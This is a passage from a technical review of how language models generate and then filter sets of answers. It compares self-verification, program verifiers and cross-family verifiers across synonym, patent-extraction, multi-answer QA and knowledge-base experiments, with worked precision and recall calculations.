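Chen and colleagues tested whether a model could repair its own lists in this way. Each of four Qwen2.5 models answered the same question ten times, with enough randomness to make the answers vary. They pooled each model's answers and asked that model about each candidate separately. They had registered a prediction that the filtered sets would score well above one-shot lists, but the results contradicted it.

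| Qwen2.5 model | One-shot F1 | Pool precision | Pool recall | Filtered precision | Filtered recall | Filtered F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 0.169 | 0.072 | 0.425 | 0.121 | 0.188 | 0.126 |
| 7B | 0.229 | 0.100 | 0.548 | 0.161 | 0.491 | 0.210 |
| 14B | 0.192 | 0.057 | 0.521 | 0.167 | 0.393 | 0.207 |
| 72B | 0.168 | 0.045 | 0.490 | 0.094 | 0.442 | 0.143 |

Filtering made three of the four models worse, and the 14B model's gain is too small to distinguish from chance.

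It is unclear which task this was, because the published table's caption labels it as the word puzzles but the numbers fit the synonym task. The one-shot scores are close to these models' synonym scores, while all but the smallest model scored above 0.4 on the word puzzles. Pooling eight samples on the word puzzles also gave the three larger models a recall between 0.65 and 0.80, well above the figures here.

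The 72B model's pool precision of 0.045 is also hard to reconcile with a puzzle that supplies fifteen words. About five of them qualify, so a pool containing half of those would need more than fifty words to have a precision that low. Chen and colleagues also cite the models' judging scores on synonyms when discussing the result, so the caption is almost certainly wrong.

We can learn little from this experiment about questions that supply their own candidates, because those questions don't require sampling. WordNet is incomplete, so some of the "wrong" candidates that the models accepted were probably right, and the filter may have worked better than it appears.

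Chen and colleagues blame both steps, because the samples missed about half the correct words and the judge could not reliably filter out the incorrect ones. The judge seems to have been the larger problem, since a perfect verifier working on the 72B model's pool could have reached an F1 of up to 0.66, nearly four times the one-shot score.

The table's averages over all questions give rough estimates of how often each judge accepted correct and wrong candidates. The 72B model accepted about 90% of the correct candidates in its pool but also 41% of the wrong ones. The 7B model accepted 90% and 52%, the 14B model 75% and 23%, and the 3B model only 44% and 25%.

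The three larger models had scored between 0.60 and 0.79 when they judged synonyms the researchers had selected. Correct words were much rarer in the sampled pools, which accounts for part of the drop. The wrong candidates also came from a different source, since the researchers had chosen the earlier ones from WordNet, while the model itself had proposed those in the pools. A model that suggests "copy" as a synonym for "archetype" is likely to say yes when asked whether it fits. Chen and colleagues likewise suggest that a model's own proposals cluster where its judgment is least reliable. Anyone estimating a judge's error rates should therefore test it on candidates from the generator it will filter, not on wrong answers written for the test.

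### Extracting parts from a patent

Filtering worked much better in *Toward Faithful and Complete Answer Construction from a Single Document*. Its method, EVE (extraction, validation and enumeration), looks for every correct answer within one text. In the experiment, the task was to find all the sensors (parts that measure things) and actuators (parts that act on them) in the technical systems described in 100 patents. Engineers need such lists for safety analysis, where they can miss a hazard if they overlook a part.

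EVE prompts the model for the complete list in up to four ways. For example, one prompt has the model list the sensors named in the text, and another has it infer which sensors the system's functions would require. EVE pools the replies, then asks the model up to four more questions about each candidate, with the patent available, and keeps candidates that get at least half the votes. The results below are averages over four models: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Qwen VL-Max.

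| Procedure | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One extraction prompt | 0.573 | 0.656 | 0.563 |
| Two prompts, pooled | 0.331 | 0.878 | 0.457 |
| Four prompts, pooled | 0.169 | 0.921 | 0.278 |
| Four prompts, then one validation question | 0.667 | 0.736 | 0.657 |
| Four prompts, then four validation questions | 0.738 | 0.814 | 0.735 |

The full procedure beats a single prompt by about 17 F1 points. The 31% improvement stated in the paper's abstract is the relative gain. Recall and precision both rise by about 16 points, so the method does not improve one by lowering the other.

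The pool's recall grew more slowly than the paper's theory predicts. The theory assumes that prompts find components independently, so each added prompt should shrink the missing share by the same factor. One prompt missed 34% of the components. Two independent prompts would miss 0.34², or about 12%, which matches the observed result. Four would miss only about 1%, but the four prompts actually missed 8%. Some components are evidently hard to find with any of these prompts, so adding similar prompts recovers few of them.

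The voting rule may also affect recall. With one, two, three and four validation questions, recall was 0.736, 0.795, 0.768 and 0.814, so it was higher with an even number of votes. The published rule accepts ties, so a candidate with two votes needs only one yes, while a candidate with three needs two. This would explain the pattern in recall, but not why precision rose and fell in the same way. Anyone copying the method should choose the voting threshold deliberately, since it determines how strict the verifier is.

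Much of the pool's low precision came from duplicates. A patent may call the same part a "front radar", an "obstacle detection sensor" and a "LiDAR unit". According to *Toward Faithful and Complete Answer Construction from a Single Document*, the models rarely accepted invalid components, and most of the remaining loss of precision came from names they failed to merge. When asked in isolation whether two such names meant the same thing, the models tended to answer no. They did better when asked whether both names referred to the same component in that document.

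Once it has the components, EVE uses ordinary program loops to combine them into possible unsafe actions. This raised the average number of scenarios per patent from 4 to 111, but that figure doesn't measure how many scenarios are correct or missing. The loops cover every combination of the components they receive, but they miss a scenario if the model didn't find both its sensor and its actuator. If the model finds 81% of each, independently, the scenarios cover only about 66% of the real pairs, even if nothing else goes wrong. The paper concludes that EVE's performance falls short of what safety-critical work requires.

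### Reading passages one at a time

Some questions have answers scattered across an encyclopedia, so no single document contains them all. For example, "Who played midfielder for Argentina?" has 98 correct answers in QAMPARI, a set of questions built from Wikipedia. In *Inter-Passage Verification for Multi-evidence Multi-answer QA*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025; not the group behind the word puzzles) adapted sample-then-filter to such questions. They gave the model a different passage each time instead of just repeating the question.

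The system retrieves 1,000 passages of about 100 words each. A reader model processes the top 200 one at a time and lists any answer that a passage fully or partly supports. For the question of who worked at both the Curtis Institute of Music and the Juilliard School, one passage mentions that Renée Longy was a colleague of someone at Juilliard. She becomes a candidate even though the passage does not say that she worked at Curtis.

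A second model then breaks the question into parts and checks whether the candidate is a person's name, whether that person worked at Curtis and whether they worked at Juilliard. For each factual part, the system retrieves one more passage, using the candidate's name in the search. The system keeps a candidate only if the model outputs "true" for every part.

The main comparison used two sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1 as the reader. The 8B model did the verification for both.

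| QAMPARI, by method | 8B precision | 8B recall | 8B F1 | 70B precision | 70B recall | 70B F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All passages in one prompt | 0.266 | 0.378 | 0.281 | 0.328 | 0.372 | 0.336 |
| Passages read separately, no filter | 0.102 | 0.695 | 0.163 | 0.278 | 0.665 | 0.354 |
| Read separately, then filtered | 0.314 | 0.602 | 0.363 | 0.372 | 0.589 | 0.407 |

The paper's main claim is an F1 gain of 11.17 points, which is the average of three gains on QAMPARI over reading passages separately with no filter. That baseline is poor for the 8B model because separate reading produces so many wrong answers. Compared with the better unfiltered method for each model, the gains are 8.2 points for 8B and 5.3 for 70B. These are still substantial, and recall is much higher than when all the passages are in one prompt.

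The gain did not extend to every reader. Chen, Wang and colleagues also tried T5, an older and smaller model, using versions that QAMPARI's creators had trained partly on its questions. With T5 as the reader, the filtered system had an F1 of 0.249, while a standard method in which T5 combines information from all the passages scored 0.302. T5's separate readings had found only 32.5% of the correct answers, which limited how many the filter could keep.

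The filtered 8B system scored 0.158 on RoMQA, a harder set of questions with 108 answers each on average. This is practically the same as the 0.155 scored by an existing system that uses GPT-4o-mini to improve its search results. The filtered 70B system scored 0.192, about five points higher than without the filter.

With the 8B reader on QAMPARI, most of the missing answers were lost before verification. About 73% of the correct answers appeared in the 200 passages. The reader extracted nearly all of them, for a recall of 70%, and verification reduced this to 60%. The researchers examined 100 correct answers that the verifier had rejected, and attributed 83 of the rejections to insufficient evidence in the retrieved passages and only 12 to a wrong judgment.

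Of 100 examined answers that had survived filtering but counted as wrong, only 38 were clearly wrong. The rest were missing from the reference list, worded differently, or more general or specific than the reference answer, such as "iPhone 15" where the reference had "iPhone". The true precision is therefore probably higher than 0.314, although the same problem affects the methods without a filter.

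Breaking the question into parts helped most when an answer had to meet more than one condition. When the verifier instead checked each candidate against the whole question, F1 for the 8B reader fell by 1.2 points on simple questions and by 8.4 points on questions that combine two conditions. Removing the extra passage lowered F1 by 1.6 and 3.1 points respectively. Retrieving more than one extra passage did not help, perhaps because irrelevant text made the verifier less accurate.

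### Filtering without a source

The 2025 LM-KBC contest on building knowledge bases shows how filtering performs when the model has to rely on memory. Contestants received an entity and a relation, such as a country and "shares a land border with", and had to list every correct answer. There could be one, several or none. They all had to use Qwen3-8B without training it further or searching outside sources.

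*Judge, Generator, Executioner* (Clay, Jiménez-Ruiz and Madhyastha, 2025) describes an entry that used the same language model to generate and judge answers. It sampled 15 candidates per question, or 18 if the relation could have several answers. The model scored each candidate from 0 to 100, and the program tried up to five times to replace those that scored too low. For relations with several answers, the program then kept only candidates that appeared at least twice. Finally, the model scored each remaining candidate three more times, and the program kept those with an average above 50.

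In an early test that compared four ways of sampling, adding a judge raised F1 from 0.02–0.03 to 0.09–0.11. Some questions in the contest have no correct answer, and the judge seems to have helped mainly by deleting wrong answers to those. A system gets full recall on such questions by leaving them blank, which probably explains why recall also rose, from about 0.03 to 0.21, even though a filter cannot find new answers. Clay and colleagues found that a completely empty file got a recall of 0.203 on the validation questions, almost the same as the filtered results.

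The final entry had an F1 of 0.216, compared with 0.200 for the contest's baseline and 0.203 for the empty file on the validation questions. The entry's recall was only 0.15 on the relation for neighbouring countries and zero on the relation for award winners. Clay and colleagues suspect that the judge was too strict.

The rule that a candidate must appear twice probably excluded some correct answers as well. The model named a few neighbouring countries again and again, and other correct ones only rarely. Suppose a correct answer has an 8% chance of appearing in each of 18 samples. It has a 78% chance of entering the pool but only a 43% chance of appearing at least twice. Agreement between samples is a reasonable way to choose a single answer, but when the task is to produce a set, it tends to exclude correct answers that the model seldom gives.

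When a candidate was a number, such as the capacity of a stadium, the judge sometimes returned that number instead of a score, a mistake unrelated to its knowledge. Any capacity above 50 could then pass. A program that reads a judge's output should reject scores outside the permitted range.

### Why the results differ

The change in precision shows how much each filter improved the ratio of correct to wrong candidates. These figures are rough because they come from averages over many questions.

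| Task and generator | Pool precision | Pool recall | Filtered precision | Improvement in the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synonyms, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.100 | 0.548 | 0.161 | 1.7 times |
| Synonyms, Qwen2.5-72B | 0.045 | 0.490 | 0.094 | 2.2 times |
| QAMPARI, Llama 8B | 0.102 | 0.695 | 0.314 | 4.0 times |
| QAMPARI, Llama 70B | 0.278 | 0.665 | 0.372 | 1.5 times |
| Patents, average of four models | 0.169 | 0.921 | 0.738 | 14 times |

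The filter for the 70B reader's answers raised F1 by five points, even though it improved the ratio less than either synonym filter in the table. The reader's pool contained two-thirds of the answers, and more than a quarter of its candidates were already correct, so even a weak filter was worth using. The synonym pools were mostly wrong. Even if a filter had improved the 72B model's ratio fourfold with the same recall, precision would have been only about 0.16 and F1 about 0.23.

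The much larger improvement on patents partly reflects the merging of duplicate names, which raises precision without removing any wrong components. Having the source probably also helped, because a model can check a patent's text for a certain sensor but must judge its own synonyms using the same knowledge that produced them. The experiments used different models and tasks, so they cannot show how much of the difference is due to the source. The QAMPARI results provide some direct evidence that source text helps, since the extra passage improved F1 and most of the false rejections examined involved missing evidence.

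A source document also limits the pool of candidates. A patent describes a limited number of parts, so repeated extraction soon finds few new ones, although it may still produce new names for the same parts. Synonym sampling, by contrast, draws on the whole vocabulary, so each further sample can add words that are not synonyms.

Filtering looks more beneficial when the baseline is weak. Almost any filter would improve on the first guesses in the LM-KBC test, and the unfiltered 8B readings on QAMPARI were similarly easy to beat. A more useful baseline is the best set the same model can produce without a filter, including one it writes after reasoning. None of the F1 gains reported here were measured against a list written after reasoning, and on the word puzzles reasoning alone had removed most of the errors in GPT-5.1's lists.

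## Choosing the verifier

When models filtered their own synonyms, they accepted so many wrong ones that the filter rarely helped. A program that checked synonyms exactly would have removed all the wrong ones, but nobody can write one. When a rule can be written as code, a program is usually the best verifier. Otherwise, the choice is between the model that generated the answers and a different model.

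### Programs and self-critique

In *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024) compared GPT-4's checks of its own answers with checks by exact verification programs. They gave GPT-4 100 problems of each of four kinds. In the Game of 24, the solver combines four given numbers by arithmetic to make 24. In graph colouring, the solver colours the points of a network so that no two linked points share a colour. Blocksworld asks for a sequence of moves that rearranges stacks of blocks, and Mystery Blocksworld does the same but obscures the names of the objects and moves.

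Self-critique requires a model to decide whether an answer is right, explain what is wrong with it, and use the explanation to write a better one. Stechly and colleagues tested these abilities separately. In the full loop, GPT-4 proposed an answer and then checked it in response to a second prompt. If it rejected the answer, the next prompt included its criticism and all earlier attempts, for up to 15 rounds. The researchers then replaced GPT-4's check with a program. Finally, they removed the feedback and repeated the original question until the program accepted an answer or they reached the sample limit.

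| Problems solved | Single answer | GPT-4 checks itself | Program replies only "wrong" | Program names the first error | Up to 15 fresh samples, program checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 36% | 38% | 28% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 2% | 38% | 37% | 40% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 60% | 87% | 68% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4% | 0% | 10% | 8% | 9% |

Self-critique made results worse on three of the four kinds of problem, while the programs improved all four. The main cause in the two worst cases was false rejection. GPT-4 rejected 96% of the correct colourings it was shown and 97% of the correct Mystery Blocksworld plans, so the loop discarded good answers and went on to worse ones. GPT-4 judged Mystery Blocksworld plans with 79.6% accuracy, but rejecting every plan would have scored 79.4%. On graph colouring, rejecting every answer would have been four percentage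 points more accurate than GPT-4.

GPT-4's written criticism was also unreliable. For example, it objected to links that did not exist in the network. Even accurate criticism from the programs made little difference on most problems, and Stechly and colleagues conclude that the gains came largely from having enough guesses and a sound verifier. In Blocksworld, however, naming the first error raised the score from 60% to 87%.

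Repeated sampling with a program as the check is sample-then-filter that stops at the first answer to pass. To collect a whole set, the system would keep sampling and save every distinct answer that passed. The experiment did not measure how many different solutions this would find. However, a judge with GPT-4's error rate on colourings would ruin any such set, because it would accept only about one in 24 correct candidates.

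A program is only as sound as the rule it encodes. If a Game of 24 checker tests whether an expression equals 24 but not whether it uses the given numbers, it will accept 12 + 12 whatever those numbers are. A sound program can still reject correct candidates. For example, a proof checker with a time limit may reject a valid proof that takes too long to check.

### Why false acceptances matter more as a search goes on

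*NOVA* (Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard, 2026) analyses a system that repeatedly generates candidates, verifies them and keeps the accepted ones. It proves that the system will eventually hold every member of a finite acceptable set and nothing else, under four conditions. The system must never lose a correct answer it has accepted, and each missing answer must keep a sufficient chance of appearing. The verifier may sometimes reject a correct answer, but must accept it with at least some fixed probability each time the answer appears. The verifier must also never accept a wrong answer.

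False rejections therefore only slow such a search, provided that a rejected answer can still be accepted later. But a language model verifier may reject the same correct answer every time, and then more sampling will not recover it.

When the verifier does accept some wrong answers, the tolerable error rate falls as the search proceeds. Let m be the probability that a fresh sample is correct and new, and u the probability that it is wrong. As before, t and f are the shares of correct and wrong candidates that the verifier accepts. If new discoveries are rare within each batch, keeping the share of wrong answers among new additions below q requires approximately

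f ≤ t · m · q / (u(1 − q)).

Suppose the verifier accepts 90% of correct candidates, half of all samples are wrong, and at most 10% of additions may be wrong. The false positive rate f can be as high as 2% while one sample in ten contains a new correct answer, but it must be below 0.02% once only one in a thousand does. GPT-4's lowest rate in the four tests above was 0.5%, which it achieved by rejecting nearly every candidate.

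The formula counts a wrong candidate each time the verifier accepts it, so it is too strict for a system that merges duplicates first. Merging first also keeps a wrong candidate from getting repeated chances to pass. If a judge's verdicts vary at random and it accepts a certain wrong candidate 5% of the time, that candidate has a 64% chance of being accepted at least once in 20 appearances. The judge should therefore give one verdict on each distinct candidate, based on a fixed number of votes, however often the candidate appears.

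### Measuring what a model adds as a verifier

Many questions have no program to check their answers. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) studied how well language models can check them instead, using 37 open-weight models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The nine benchmarks included logic puzzles, school mathematics and factual questions. Each verifier saw a problem and a proposed answer, reasoned about them, and returned "correct" or "incorrect".

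They measured the benefit by what they call verifier gain:

gain = precision − p,

where p is the share of the generator's answers that are correct and precision is that of the answers the verifier accepts. In terms of the acceptance rates t and f, this is

gain = p(1 − p)(t − f) / (pt + (1 − p)f).

The gain in precision is positive whenever the verifier accepts a larger share of correct answers than of wrong ones. If the generator is right half the time, a verifier that accepts 90% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones raises precision from 0.50 to 0.82, a gain of 0.32.

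Verifier gain is meant to predict the improvement from sampling answers until the verifier accepts one. Lu and colleagues tested this procedure on 144 pairings of 12 models, with a limit of either three or ten attempts per problem. The prediction matched the measured improvement more closely with ten attempts, as expected, since the formula assumes unlimited attempts.

The prediction can still be wrong when problems differ in difficulty. For example, a generator might always solve one problem and never solve another, while the verifier accepts every correct answer and 10% of wrong ones. Precision over both problems is then 0.91, a gain of 0.41 over the generator's accuracy. But resampling does not help, because the generator already solves the first problem and every answer to the second is wrong. An average gain should therefore be reported with results for individual problems.

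A more serious limitation for answer sets is that the measure does not reflect how many correct answers the verifier rejects. Suppose a pool contains all ten correct answers to a question and ten wrong ones.

| Verifier | Correct accepted | Wrong accepted | Verifier gain | F1 of the set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very strict | 5% | 0.1% | 0.48 | 0.10 |
| Moderate | 90% | 20% | 0.32 | 0.86 |

A system that needs only one answer could use the very strict verifier and keep sampling until an answer passes. That verifier is nearly useless for producing a complete set, despite its higher gain. Verifier gain is therefore evidence about a filtered set's precision, but the set's recall must be measured separately.

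### Self-checking and other model families

Lu and colleagues found that verification helped least when models checked their own answers, somewhat more when they checked answers from other models in the same family, and most when they checked answers from a different family. Models that were better at solving problems accepted more of their own wrong answers than weaker models did, and they did not gain more from checking themselves.

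The pattern was strongest in models trained to reason at length, such as Qwen3 and versions of DeepSeek-R1, which gained almost nothing from a separate self-check. Lu and colleagues suggest that these models have already checked their work while solving the problem. Phrases such as "wait" or "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's, compared with 1–2% for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. This is rough evidence, because a model can write "let me check" without finding any errors. But it suggests that reasoning models do part of the verification while generating an answer, so the remaining mistakes are ones that the first check missed and a second may well miss too.

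The results for GPT-4 may not fully apply today. A separate self-check often did harm in 2024, but it was mostly redundant for the later reasoning models. However, Lu and colleagues did not include planning problems, so their results do not show whether later models still reject nearly every correct plan in Mystery Blocksworld. Their largest model had 72 billion parameters, and current commercial models may also behave differently.

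Comparing Qwen models before and after this later training gives more direct evidence. Training improved average solving accuracy by 8.2% for Qwen2.5 and 35.4% for Qwen3. It also made both families more likely to accept their own wrong answers, which reduced the gain from self-checking. The gain from using them to check other families' answers increased.

One explanation is that related models make similar mistakes. Lu and colleagues converted solutions into vectors representing their content and measured how similar each pair of models' solutions were. The verifier accepted more wrong answers when the solutions were more similar. Among the 108 pairings of models from different families, greater similarity also went with a smaller gain from verification.

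Correlated errors matter just as much when several judges vote on a set. If two judges each accept 20% of wrong candidates and their errors are independent, only 4% of wrong candidates pass both. If they make exactly the same errors, 20% still pass, and the second judge adds computation without rejecting any more wrong candidates. However, requiring two independent judges to agree also rejects more correct candidates. If each judge accepts 90% of correct candidates, only 81% pass both.

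The advantage of using a verifier from a different family may come partly from differences in generator strength. A strong model that checks itself looks for a strong generator's errors, but its average across other families includes much weaker generators, whose errors may be easier to spot. The average gains do not separate this effect from that of using a different family. For a given generator, it is safer to compare several verifiers on its candidates than to assume that an unrelated model will do better.

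Verification also helps more when a question is easier to check than to solve. Gains were larger for mathematics, sudoku and 3SAT, a logic puzzle that asks for true or false values that satisfy a list of conditions. They were smaller for general knowledge and specialised science, where checking an answer takes much the same knowledge as producing it. The same is often true of questions that ask for every member of a category, unless the verifier has a document to consult. Chen and colleagues did not try a judge from a different model family on their synonym pools, so it is unknown how much of that failure a different judge would have fixed.

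### How difficulty and strength interact

In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of strength more directly. They used GPT-4o and 14 open-weight models as both generators and verifiers on problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. Verifiers accepted more of the correct answers on easier problems, but their ability to reject wrong answers did not vary consistently with difficulty.

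Verifiers rejected far fewer wrong solutions when the generator was strong. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of wrong mathematical solutions by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those by the stronger Qwen3-32B. The two Qwen models may share some errors, which could exaggerate this difference, but the same trend appeared with nearly every verifier. Wrong solutions from weak generators often contained contradictions or other visible errors, while those from strong generators tended to follow consistently from an early mistake, which made them convincing.

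A stronger verifier helped most on problems of medium difficulty. On hard mathematics problems, verifiers' accuracy, averaged over correct and wrong answers, levelled off at around 65% even as they became better at solving problems. GPT-4o and the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B offered similar gains on very easy problems, on very hard problems, and with strong generators, mainly because neither helped much. The smaller model costs less in these cases, but its benefit is still small.

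Verification also narrowed the gap between weaker and stronger generators. On 181 fairly easy mathematics problems, Google's Gemma2-9B trailed Gemma2-27B by 10.3 points before GPT-4o filtered their answers and by 2.5 points afterwards. Over the full range of problems, most such gaps shrank by 30–50%. This benefit may not extend to answer sets, because filtering cannot add answers that only the larger model would have proposed.

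Zhou and colleagues also found that verifiers tended to solve the problem themselves and compare results. On hard problems, 39% of the false rejections they examined contained a mistake in the verifier's own solution. This method is reasonable when a question has one right answer, but if it has six, a verifier that finds one and rejects anything different will discard the other five. The study could not reveal this fault because each of its problems had a single reference answer. A prompt for judging set members should instruct the model to test the candidate against each condition in the question, and state that other correct answers exist.

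### Learning to verify without learning to generate

In these tests of ready-made models, those that solved problems better were generally better verifiers too. However, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) prove in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* that a verifier does not have to be able to produce the answers it recognises.

Their theorem concerns a way of scoring answers with a language model's own probabilities. Let π_ref(y|x) be the probability that the original model gives answer y to question x, and π(y|x) the probability after training. The score is

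r(x, y) = β[ln π(y|x) − ln π_ref(y|x)],

where β is a positive constant. An answer scores well if training has made it more likely than before, even if it remains very unlikely. The scores make a good verifier if, for each question, every correct answer beats every wrong one by at least some margin δ.

A model can rank answers perfectly and still almost never produce a correct one. Suppose we multiply the original probability of every correct answer by e^(δ/β), leave the wrong answers alone, and rescale so that the total is 1. Rescaling shifts all the scores for a question by the same amount, so each correct answer now scores exactly δ more than each wrong one. But the total probability of a correct answer grows by a factor of at most e^(δ/β). If that factor is 100 and the original model gave a correct answer once in a trillion attempts, the new model does so at most once in ten billion.

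This proves only that such a model can exist, so Razin and colleagues tested whether training would produce one. They trained Pythia-1B, a small language model, to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start. Checking a proposed route is easy, but mathematicians know of no fast method for finding one in every network. Each training example paired an ordering of the points that formed such a route with one that did not. On new networks, the trained model scored the correct ordering higher in 99.3% of pairs. When asked to generate routes, it produced no correct ones, even for the networks in its training data.

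For answer sets, the result supports training a specialised verifier and leaving generation to another model. But the test was easier than filtering a pool of candidates. The model compared one correct ordering with one wrong one, whereas a filter needs a cut-off score that works for each candidate on its own. Almost every random ordering of a large network is wrong, so even a low false-acceptance rate could fill the set with wrong orderings.

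### Dividing a budget between generating and checking

The best verifier, such as a laboratory test or a specialist's opinion, may be too expensive to use on every candidate. A common compromise is to generate many candidates, rank them with a cheap scoring model and verify only the most promising. *Adaptive Generate-Rank-Verify* (Dughmi, Haghifam and Kalayci, 2026) shows how to do this at the lowest cost when one verified answer is enough.

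Let g be the cost of generating and scoring a candidate, v the cost of verifying it, and h its probability of passing, given its score. If these probabilities are known, the best policy is to verify a candidate when h exceeds a threshold τ and otherwise discard it. The threshold satisfies

v · E[max(h − τ, 0)] = τ · g,

where E is the average over fresh candidates, and the expected total cost is v/τ.

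Suppose generating a candidate takes 1 unit of compute and verifying it takes 10. One candidate in ten gets a high score and has a 50% chance of passing, while the rest have a 2% chance. The threshold for verifying a candidate is then a 25% chance of passing, so only high-scoring candidates are worth checking. Finding a correct answer this way takes 40 units on average, compared with about 162 if every candidate is verified.

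The same policy misses answers when the task is to find all of them. In this example, about 26% of the correct candidates have low scores and never reach the verifier. Among candidates already generated, checking costs 20 per correct candidate in the high-scoring group and 500 in the low-scoring group. A person compiling a set has to decide whether another answer is worth 500, while a person who needs only one answer can stop at the first success. Duplicates of answers already checked should not go to the verifier.

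In practice the probabilities are unknown. Dughmi and colleagues propose a method that works in rounds, each with a larger budget than the last. It generates more candidates, ranks all the unchecked ones together and verifies those at the top until one passes. The method assumes only that a higher score never means a lower chance of passing. They prove that its expected cost is at most 154 times the ideal. This guarantee is loose, but the method did well in tests against policies that generate and verify the same number of candidates for every problem. The cheapest such policy that always succeeded cost 2.9 times as much as this method on competition mathematics and 5.5 times as much on programming. These tests excluded problems for which no sample was correct.

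More verification does not always bring better results. *Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation via Learned Heuristics over Categorical Structure* (2026) reports that checking every intermediate step of mathematical solutions took 64 verifier calls and gave 45.0% accuracy, while a selective method took 54 calls and reached 51.8%. This too was a search for single answers. The set-up in *Online Verification of Language Model Responses Under Cost Constraints* (2026) is closer to membership judgment. Responses arrive one at a time, and the system can use one of several inexpensive verifiers or spend more to get the true label. Someone filtering a set could likewise send only the doubtful candidates to a specialist, although the saving depends on the inexpensive verifier giving low confidence to the candidates it gets wrong.

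### Testing a verifier on the generator's own candidates

You can measure how a verifier handles a particular generator's mistakes by running the generator on a sample of typical questions, with the same prompts and settings as in real use. You then pool its answers, merge duplicates, and have the verifier judge every distinct candidate.

Next, a person or another trusted source has to label some of the candidates without seeing the verdicts. The sample should include rejected candidates as well as accepted ones. Suppose there are 1,000 candidates, of which the verifier accepts 200. The labeller checks 100 from each group at random, and finds that 70 of the accepted ones and 5 of the rejected ones are correct. Scaling up gives these estimates:

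| | Correct | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 140 | 60 | 200 |
| Rejected | 40 | 760 | 800 |
| All candidates | 180 | 820 | 1,000 |

Filtering with the verifier raises precision from 0.18 to 0.70, a verifier gain of 0.52. The verifier accepts 7% of wrong candidates and rejects 22% of correct ones. Labelling only the accepted candidates would have given the right precision but missed the 40 correct answers that the verifier rejected.

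The false rejection rate is the least certain of these figures because it depends on five correct answers among 100 rejected candidates. A 95% confidence interval for that share runs from about 2% to 11%, which puts the false rejection rate between 11% and 39%. Any extra labelling should therefore go to the rejected group. Breaking the results down by question would also show whether a few easy questions account for most of the correct answers.

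The same labels can test other verifiers, including one from a different model family. Each labelled candidate must keep its weight, so here an accepted one stands for two candidates and a rejected one for eight. The final test should compare the filtered set with the best list the generator can write after reasoning, without a filter. This requires some questions with complete answer keys, because the labels don't cover answers missing from the pool. If testing leads to a new prompt or acceptance threshold, a fresh batch of questions should confirm the improvement.

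The whole test needs repeating whenever the generator changes, even if the verifier stays the same. With Qwen2.5-72B as the verifier, changing the generator from Llama-3.1-8B to Qwen3-32B would have raised the share of wrong solutions accepted from 32% to 83%.

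## Checking a list for missing answers

Even a perfect verifier checks only the candidates the generator produced, so the resulting list may be valid but incomplete.

### What a perfect judge cannot settle

Consider a question whose answers are whole numbers from 1 to 100. A model has listed 3, 17 and 42. A reviewer with a perfect judge confirms these three numbers, then asks about 60 others and gets "no" each time. That leaves 37 numbers, and 88 is one of them. Two possible acceptable sets are

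A = {3, 17, 42}

B = {3, 17, 42, 88}.

The judge would have given the same 63 answers whether the set was A or B. A reviewer who would declare the list complete if the set were A would therefore wrongly do the same if it were B. Choosing each question based on earlier answers doesn't help, because those answers are also the same in both cases.

Chen and colleagues prove the general version. They assume that the reviewer cannot ask about every candidate outside the list and has no other information about how large the acceptable set is or what it covers. Two possible sets then always exist that would give the same answers to the reviewer's questions but differ in what the list omits.

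The reviewer, whether a person or a language model, may still find an omission by happening to ask about 88, but would have to ask all 97 questions to prove the list complete.

Random checks can put a likely upper limit on the number of missing answers. If a reviewer picks 300 unlisted candidates at random and none of them belongs on the list, we can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of all unlisted candidates do. But if there are 10,000 unlisted candidates, almost 100 answers could still be missing. Random checks are therefore least useful when correct answers are rare, as synonyms are within a whole vocabulary.

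### Review that only deletes

Many systems ask a model to criticise a draft list and remove whatever it finds wrong. Deleting only wrong entries raises precision but leaves recall unchanged. Chen and colleagues point out that repeating the review does not change recall either, so the same answers are still missing after ten rounds.

Real reviewers also delete some correct entries, which lowers recall. Suppose 25 answers are acceptable, and a draft contains 20 of them along with 10 wrong ones. In each round, the reviewer removes half of the remaining wrong answers and 5% of the remaining correct ones.

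| Rounds of review | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| 5 | 0.98 | 0.62 | 0.76 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.48 | 0.65 |

Two rounds of review improve this list, but ten leave it worse than the draft. Someone who checked only the remaining entries would see steady improvement, because almost all of them are correct. The decline would be smaller if the reviewer objected to the same few correct answers each round instead of removing new ones.

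To find a missing answer, the reviewer has to generate one that isn't on the list. This is the same kind of task as producing the list, so a model that listed the answers badly may also be bad at finding the ones it missed.

### Planting errors for a model to find

Chen and colleagues tested this by planting errors in lists of synonyms. For each of 240 meanings, they made three versions of the answer list: the exact WordNet set, the set with two wrong words added, and the set with two correct words removed. They asked three Qwen2.5 models to review each list and name any words to remove or add. They counted a wrong word as caught only if the model named it for removal, and a missing word as recovered only if the model named it as an addition.

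| Reviewer | Wrong words caught | Missing words recovered | Words removed per clean list | Unsupported words added per clean list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71% | 10% | 2.06 | 1.10 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 86% | 15% | 1.83 | 1.18 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 86% | 37.5% | 1.09 | 5.46 |

The two smaller models caught wrong words six to seven times as often as they recovered missing ones. They added about one word per list even when nothing was missing from the WordNet set, so they didn't miss words simply because they rarely added any. When a word was missing, they usually didn't name the right one.

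The 72B model recovered more of the missing words but also made many more unsupported additions. Each list was missing two words, so a recovery rate of 37.5% means the model restored an average of 0.75 words per list. If it also added 5.46 unsupported words per list, as it did on clean lists, only about 12% of its additions would be correct. The same calculation gives about 15% for the 7B model and 20% for the 14B model.

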